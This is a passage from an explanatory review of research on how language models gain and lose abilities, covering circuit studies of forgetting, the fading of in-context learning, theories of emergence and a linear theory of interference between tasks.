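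In the original model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some of the heads find the right object's position in the text, others pass that position along, and the rest retrieve the object. When the researchers kept only these heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 72% or 73% in the arithmetic models, while random sets of the same size scored close to zero. The arithmetic models' own circuits had about 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

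Prakash and colleagues then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and copied the output of the fetching heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. This alone raised the original model to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning had improved the existing mechanism rather than replacing it. But the study covers only one skill, and that skill improved. The circuit for a skill that arithmetic training made worse might have changed quite differently.

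### Circuits after supervised and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and KL divergence only partly explains the difference. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for a reason in its circuits.

To find a circuit, they took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule, and gave each attention head a mask m between 0 and 1:

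head's output = (1 − m) × (output on the original question) + m × (output on the altered question)

An automatic procedure then adjusted the masks to make the model give the altered question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads with masks near 1 make up the circuit. The researchers did this separately for the original model, the supervised model and the reinforcement-learning model.

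They call a head vulnerable if

m(supervised) < m(reinforcement) − δ

where δ is a chosen margin. This definition has a flaw, because it doesn't include the original model. If a head's mask was 0.2 originally, stayed at 0.2 after supervised training and rose to 0.9 after reinforcement learning, the head could count as vulnerable even though supervised training had done nothing to it.

The share of the original circuit that remained is easier to interpret. The last column gives the share we would expect if each later circuit were a random set of heads of the same size.

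| Model | Heads in the circuit, out of 576 | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | | |
| Supervised | About 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement | About 296 | 68% | 51% |

The supervised model's 52% is barely above chance. Supervised training may have reorganised nearly the whole circuit, or the search may be so noisy that repeating it on an unchanged model would pick many different heads. Running the search twice on the original model would help to tell these explanations apart.

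The comparison of training methods is also confounded, because the reinforcement-learning model started from the supervised one and so had both kinds of training. If the figures are right, reinforcement learning may have brought some of the original heads back. In the runs that did best on the new task, the share of original heads rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second passes through the data with reinforcement learning, but fell from 63.5% to 59.0% with supervised training.

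A bigger problem is that these circuits are for chemistry questions, while the forgetting was measured on tests of other abilities, such as common sense and programming. A head that has dropped out of the chemistry circuit may still function as before on other tasks. So although Rojas Nunez and colleagues intervened in the network to find the circuits, the link they report between losing heads and forgetting is a correlation. They could test whether one causes the other by copying head outputs from the original model into the supervised one, as Prakash and colleagues did in the other direction, and checking whether the old scores recover.

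The study found another exception to the KL rule, in which the reinforcement-learning model kept more of its earlier abilities despite a larger KL divergence from the original.

### Losing an ability without a new task

A network can also lose an ability while it keeps training on the same data. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. The eight always included other drawings of the ninth character. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

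To measure copying alone, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each test. The networks learned to copy well, then gradually lost the ability while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability reached its peak, while Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

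Making the networks deeper didn't prevent the decline. Making them wider slowed it, and the right amount of weight decay seemed to stop it. Weight decay had this effect when the researchers applied it to the part that processed the images or to the feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. Other research has found memorised facts in the feed-forward layers, so this result fits the idea that memorised labels were displacing the copying. In grokking, weight decay helps a general method replace memorised answers, but in these networks the general method came first and then faded.

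*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two attention layers. At first, the network copied labels with an induction circuit, in which first-layer heads record the previous token and second-layer heads find the match. The network later replaced this strategy with one in which it remembered which label belonged to a character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

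The researchers located the change by swapping layers between checkpoints. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, nearly all of them behaved as before, including those from the period when copying was strongest. When they fixed the first layer as it was at some point in training, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that point. The loss therefore came from the first layer, whose heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second layer still found a label and copied it.

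Half of the old circuit survived and was still useful. A network trained on data that could be predicted only by copying made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the original network's second layer as it was at the end of training.

To explain why copying fades, they propose a simple formula:

loss = (copying error + μ) × (memory error) + α × competition

If μ is zero, perfecting either method brings the first part of the loss to zero, so the network learns copying, which is faster to learn, and keeps it. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ times the memory error, so training keeps improving the memory. Because the competition term penalises keeping both methods, memory eventually replaces copying.

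The formula suggested a way to prevent the loss. In the original data, the prompt contained a different drawing of the matching character, which may have made copying slightly less reliable than memory. When the researchers used the identical drawing, copying persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, although even with the original data, copying in that network had only partly faded by the end of the run.

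None of these experiments used a large language model. Singh and Chan's team noted in 2023 that nobody had documented such fading in one, and suggested that the many rare words in ordinary text might delay it.

### Disagreement about the affected layers

These studies don't agree on where in a network the damage occurs:

| Study | Network and further training | Layers affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
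| Ramasesh and colleagues | Image classifiers, new classes | Later | Restoring old layers |
| Jain and colleagues | Small transformers, a new counting task | Often the later half | Deleting neurons |
| Zheng and colleagues | Transformer, new invented facts | Lower, at least in part | Freezing layers during training |
| Singh and colleagues (2025) | Two-layer transformer, same data for longer | First | Exchanging layers between checkpoints |
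| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science questions | All, but more in the middle and later layers | Comparing circuits |

Better methods alone won't remove the conflict, because the first four results all come from interventions. Freezing the lower layers preserved some of the old facts in Zheng's experiments, yet the lower layers of Ramasesh's image classifiers hardly changed. One likely reason is that nearly all pictures contain edges and textures, so lower layers trained on one set of images also suit another. Training on new facts about invented people may change the lower layers more. "First" and "later" also mean something rather different in a two-layer network than in one with dozens of layers. A developer who protected only the later layers of a language model because of the results on images could easily protect the wrong ones.

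### An unreliable account of the largest models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) claims to explain forgetting in very large models. It reports fine-tuning twenty models on programming, then mathematics, then medicine. Ten are open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and ten are closed models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. The paper attributes the forgetting to attention in the early layers becoming too diffuse and to large changes in the middle feed-forward layers. In models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, it also cites changes in that routing.

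There are good reasons to doubt all of these results. The paper doesn't explain how an outside researcher fine-tuned the ten closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. It reports the same programming score for Llama 4 Scout, 35.1%, after training on mathematics in one table and after training on both mathematics and medicine in another. Its reference list says a well-known 2018 paper appeared at the "Micro-Conference on Machine Learning", apparently meaning the International Conference on Machine Learning.

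The paper also says its code is public but gives no link, and it offers the records for the closed models only on request. It reports that restoring the original model's internal states brought back some programming ability. This result would be valuable if other researchers could check it, but without the code and data, the claims about the middle layers shouldn't count as evidence for or against the other studies.

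## Theories of sudden gain and of interference

Experiments on circuits explain how particular networks gained or lost particular skills. Theorists have asked more generally why training should produce sudden gains, and how much a network's existing skills should deteriorate when it learns a new one.

### Small jumps that add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how a model's average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. (Their "quantization" does not mean storing weights in fewer bits.) They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a method for continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. They also assume that networks learn the most useful pieces first and that usefulness follows a power law, so the share of tokens that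 depend on the k-th most useful piece is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

The smooth curve comes from adding up the pieces the network still lacks. If each token depends on one piece, and lacking any piece costs the same extra loss, the loss that remains after n pieces is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + 1/(n+3)^(α+1) + ...

For large n, this sum is close to n^−α/α, so the remaining loss is itself a power law. Here are the figures for α = 1, if a missing piece costs a loss of 1:

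| Pieces learned | Share of tokens that need the latest piece | Average loss remaining | Compared with half as many pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.392 | |
| 2 | 15% | 0.240 | 0.61 times |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.135 | 0.56 times |
| 8 | 0.95% | 0.071 | 0.53 times |
| 16 | 0.24% | 0.037 | 0.52 times |
| 32 | 0.06% | 0.019 | 0.51 times |
| 64 | 0.015% | 0.009 | 0.50 times |

When the network learns the 64th piece, the loss on the tokens that need it drops from 1 to 0 at once, but the average falls by only 0.00015. Real language models improve far more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that exponent, a network would need more than 4,000 times as many pieces to halve the remaining loss.

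If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), because rarer pieces take more text to learn. As a rough check, the Chinchilla formula's exponent for parameters is 0.34, which implies 0.25 for data, and the fitted data exponent is 0.28.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a rival theory, the Domino model, that makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results. Both theories fail if the k-th piece is needed exactly 1/k as often as the first, because α is then zero and a larger model would gain nothing.

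Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers designed the data to suit it.

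The results for language were less clear, because the Pythia models' loss dropped at one model size on some tokens but improved over several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several pieces. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain a sudden improvement by one piece and a gradual one by many. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

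They then looked for the pieces in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, computed the gradient for each, and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One group contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. If the groups are pieces, their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement means little because the slope is −(α+1), so the result allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. The value measured from the loss was 0.083.

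A power law in the loss can't confirm the theory either, because other assumptions also produce one. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), networks must cross barriers between one solution and the next. If the barrier heights are exponentially distributed, the waiting times follow a power law. Frequencies are easier to check in board games, where researchers can count positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law, though a position isn't the same as a skill.

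### Combinations that nobody wrote down

Michaud's theory treats skills as independent, but most tasks need several at once, and there are far more combinations of skills than texts. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, asked how a model could become competent at combinations it had never seen.

Their main assumption is that each passage draws on k skills, picked at random from a fixed list, and that a reader needs all k to understand it. Multiple-choice questions test this understanding. One of their examples is the well-known sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To say who feared violence, a reader has to understand how pronouns work and know something about councils and demonstrations. People are certain of the answer, so if a model gives each group a probability of 50%, its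 entire loss of 0.69 on the question is avoidable.

Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss on such questions closely tracks its avoidable loss on ordinary text, which is the loss above the minimum any model could reach. Chinchilla's avoidable loss is only about 0.25, which helps explain why small changes in the total can matter.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of passages. The mistakes could all involve the same skill, which would leave the model hopeless at it. But because passages mix skills at random, no set of passages that size can be overloaded with a large share of all the skills. The theorem, slightly rearranged, is that at least 1 − a of the skills go wrong on no more than bθ of their passages, as long as b is above 1, ab is below 1, and

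H(θ) < k·θ·KL(ab, a)

Here H(θ) = −θ·ln θ − (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ), and KL(ab, a) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ab and one that lands heads with probability a. If the model fails on 10% of passages and each passage needs 8 skills, then for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than 31% of the passages that need the skill. With 16 skills per passage, this limit falls to 24%. Arora and Goyal therefore expect complex text to teach skills more effectively than simple text, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

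Joining passages in pairs extends the result to combinations of skills. If a model fails on 5% of single passages, at most 10% of the pairs contain a failure. Each pair of passages uses 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The theorem therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills at a 5% failure rate as it gave for single skills at 10%. Halving the avoidable loss again gives the same guarantee for groups of four skills.

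Under the Chinchilla formula, increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at 10,000 individual skills. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, with proportionally more parameters, should be good at the majority of groups of eight of these skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such groups, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

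The argument assumes the scaling law, which describes the loss on new text. New text is full of new combinations of skills, so a model whose loss on it keeps falling must be handling those combinations somehow. This ability follows from the falling loss, but the theory does not explain how gradient descent produces it.

The assumption of random mixing is also doubtful, because text about physics often uses algebra but seldom rhymes. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or news, but they can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. Their guarantee covers most combinations of skills, but not any particular one, and applies only to text like the training text. It also implies gradual improvement, which they call "slow emergence", so it doesn't explain jumps. Their only direct illustration is a conversation in which they asked a chatbot to show several language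 skills in a couple of lines.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds an order to the skills, so that advanced ones require simpler ones. In this version, a model learns to combine skills only after training on enough texts in which pairs of them occur together.

### When scattered facts join up

Percolation theory, a branch of physics, describes how separate links suddenly form one large network as more are added. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to how a model generalises from facts.

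Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic, and that a lawyer walks. It has never read about a stoic lawyer, but a chain leads from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic", so it could infer that "stoic lawyer" makes sense. If all it has read about telephones is that they ring, no chain leads from "telephone" to "stoic".

To find the threshold, let E be the number of things, K the number of properties, and p the chance that the training text has linked any given thing to any given property. A thing has links to about p·K properties, and each of those has links to about p·E things. One trip out and back therefore multiplies the number of things reached by about p²·E·K. If this is below 1, the chains soon die out. If it is above 1, they spread through much of the network. The threshold is

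p = 1/√(E·K)

which corresponds to about √(E·K) links in total.

Lubana and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. For a language of this size, the threshold is about 4,000 of the 1.62 million possible links within the classes, or one in 400. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences.

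The model took longer to learn descriptions such as "stoic". Memorising the pairs it had seen would have given it a score of at most 15 to 20% on these, but it eventually reached 30 to 35%, so it must have been inferring new pairs. When the researchers varied the number of properties, the point at which this improvement began scaled with the square root of that number, as the theory predicts.

The theory was less accurate for unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions. It predicted that the wait would double with four times as many properties, but the measured exponent of 1.5 means the wait grows eightfold. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this.

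Even where the exponent is right, the theory doesn't give the number of steps. The model began to infer new pairs after about 10,000 steps, each with a fresh batch of sentences, and by then it had probably been trained on far more than 4,000 pairs. Perhaps a pair has to appear several times before the link counts, but the researchers would have to measure how many.

### Waiting for attention to form

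In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a different obstacle, finding the right token. Their simplest network reads T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and has to compute an answer from a single token that is always in the same position. It must learn both which position to read and how to compute the answer from the token there.

At first the network attends to all the tokens equally, so the right one gets only 1/T of its attention and provides a faint signal about what to do. And until the network has some idea of what to do, looking at the right token doesn't reduce its error, so nothing pushes its attention there. Let w be its progress on the computation and s the amount by which the right token's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they obey

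rate of change of w = (1 + s)/(T√d)

rate of change of s = w/(T√d)

Progress on the computation therefore comes first. Then each quantity speeds up the other, and both grow exponentially. Networks turn scores into attention in a way that makes the change look even sharper. With 512 tokens, the correct token starts with 0.2% of the attention. If its score leads the others by 1, its share rises only to 0.5%. A lead of 6.2 raises it to half, and a lead of 9 raises it to 94%.

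This order of events agrees with patching experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, in which a model just before its jump had almost everything it needed except the right attention pattern.

Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the wait should be proportional to T√d. Zucchet and colleagues compared this with three sets of experiments. The table gives the power of each quantity to which the wait is proportional:

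| | Length of the text | Numbers per token, or size of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 0.5 |
| Simplified network | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two-layer transformer, similar task | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Transformer that recalls paired symbols | 2.25 | 0.79 |

The theory is almost exact for the network it describes. For real transformers, it correctly predicts the direction of changes but not their size, which also depends on the training algorithm. In the recall task, which requires an induction head, doubling the number of pairs made the wait before the model learned the task nearly five times as long. The researchers suspect the wait grew this much because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together.

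The theory also predicts that repetition speeds up learning. If the relevant token occurs B times in the text, the network gives it B times as much attention from the start, and the wait is 1/B as long. In the recall task, repetition within a text made learning up to 4 times as fast, and using some symbols more often across the training data made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition taught the network shortcuts that failed on text without repetition, such as choosing whichever value appeared most often.

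All this concerns when a jump happens within one training run. A model could lack an ability because its training ended before the jump, and a larger model that learned faster would then seem to have an emergent ability. Zucchet and colleagues leave open how many of the reported cases this explains. This explanation wouldn't account for the minimum model size that Zhao found for addition in repeated runs.

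### Whether a jump is enough

Krakauer and colleagues count a jump in ability as emergence only if the network reorganises internally in a way that a new, simpler description can capture. The network that learned to add on a circle comes close to meeting this standard, because researchers can describe it with a few waves and watched its circuit form. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition doesn't meet it, because nobody has found such a description of how GPT-3 adds. Michaud's indivisible pieces would provide such a description for a whole language model if anyone could list them.

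Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance improves sharply, several tasks improve together, and the model learns some structure in the data at the same time that explains the improvement. Grammar in their artificial language meets this standard. Someone who knows what the structure is can directly measure when the model learns it and expect the related tasks to improve soon after.

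Both tests are better than looking for a jump on a graph, because a change of metric can't create a structure inside a network. But they are much harder to apply. For most abilities on the 2022 lists, we don't know whether they would pass.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, count intelligence as emergent if a model's performance settles to a definite value as its data, parameters and training steps all grow without limit. This definition has little to do with jumps in ability. They prove conditions for emergence, one of which is that layers beyond a certain depth must not increase the distance between two inputs. By their criteria, models designed like GPT-2 show emergence and models designed like GPT-1 don't. Even if the proofs are correct, a result about a whole design can't explain why one size of GPT-3 could add and the next size down could not.

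### How much one task disturbs another

Forgetting has a simpler theory, at least for networks with a single layer of weights and no other complications. The two-weight example extends to any number of weights. Suppose the output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and training on an example of task B continues until the output is right. Every step moves the weights in the direction of B's input, xB, so the total movement is c·xB for some number c. This changes the output on B by c·|xB|², where |xB|² is the sum of the squares of B's inputs. To cancel the initial error e (output minus target), c must be −e/|xB|². Therefore

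change in output on A = −e·(xA·xB)/|xB|²

In the original example, the error was 1, the overlap was 1 and the squared length of (1, 1) was 2, so the output on A fell by 0.5.

The learning rate drops out of the formula. Smaller steps take longer but lead to the same weights, so in this simple case a lower learning rate doesn't reduce forgetting if training continues until the new task is fully learned. This may partly explain why Padmanabhan's model kept more of its mathematics at a lower learning rate but learned less of the news.

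According to *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents* (2017), forgetting in nonlinear networks is less well understood, but it also tends to be severe when the information for different tasks overlaps heavily.

Evron and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study longer sequences of tasks. They measure forgetting by the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, and call it catastrophic only if the worst case over all possible collections of tasks does not shrink to zero as the sequence goes on. They prove that this worst case does shrink to zero for some orders of tasks.

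We can see how this happens with two tasks that the same weights can solve. Suppose A's input has length 1, and the weights are a distance of 1 from the nearest common solution once the model has first learned A. If the angle between the two inputs is φ and the trainer alternates between the tasks, the squared error on A after the m-th round of B is

(cos φ)^(4m−2) · (sin φ)²

| Rounds of B | Inputs 10° apart | 45° apart | 80° apart |
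|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.000001 | Almost 0 |

The two-weight example uses a 45° angle, which gives the largest error after one round. This fits the finding of Ramasesh's team that partly similar tasks interfere most. After ten rounds, only the nearly identical inputs still have a noticeable error. Their error was small to begin with, but each round corrects very little of it. Forgetting in the example isn't catastrophic by Evron's definition, although the model loses half its answer on A in the first round. The definition assumes that training continues through a long sequence, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model once and releases it gets the result in the top row.

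For a network with many layers, a similar formula holds for one small training step:

change in output on A ≈ −η·e·(gA·gB)

Here η is the learning rate, and gA and gB list how steeply the outputs on A and B change with each weight. In a linear network these slopes are the inputs, which stay fixed. In a deep network the slopes change during training, so the overlap measured at the start may be wrong a thousand steps later.

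### Forecasting a named ability

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will learn a skill from how often that skill would help predict the training text. If models need a billion training tokens to learn a skill that one token in 10,000 requires, they should need 100 billion to learn one that a single token in a million requires. Forecasting exploit writing this way would require counting the places in the training data where that skill helps, which nobody knows how to do. The forecast also assumes that all skills are equally hard to learn. In Baherwani's bit-selection task, the network needed every output bit equally often, yet it learned them at different times.

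The percolation and sparse-attention theories can predict how long an ability will take to appear once someone has measured that time in one case. For example, a researcher who knows how long a simplified network takes with 64 tokens can multiply by about 8 to predict the time with 512. To do this for an ability in a language model, the researcher would first have to know which facts must connect or which tokens the model must find. So far, researchers have learned such things by studying models that already had the ability. Arora and Goyal's theory can't be used to predict which ability will appear, because its guarantee covers most skills without identifying them.

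These theories also don't predict which training runs will succeed. Zucchet's equations give one waiting time for each task and network, but the Pythia models' waiting times varied with the random seed.

Losses should be easier to forecast than gains, because the ability already exists and a developer can test it. Before fine-tuning, the developer could compute the overlap between the slopes for a set of old test questions and the slopes for the new training data. A large overlap and a large error on the new data would be a warning that the model might lose the ability. This check wouldn't show whether later training would erase the ability or only hide it, and it would cover only the abilities for which the developer had test questions.
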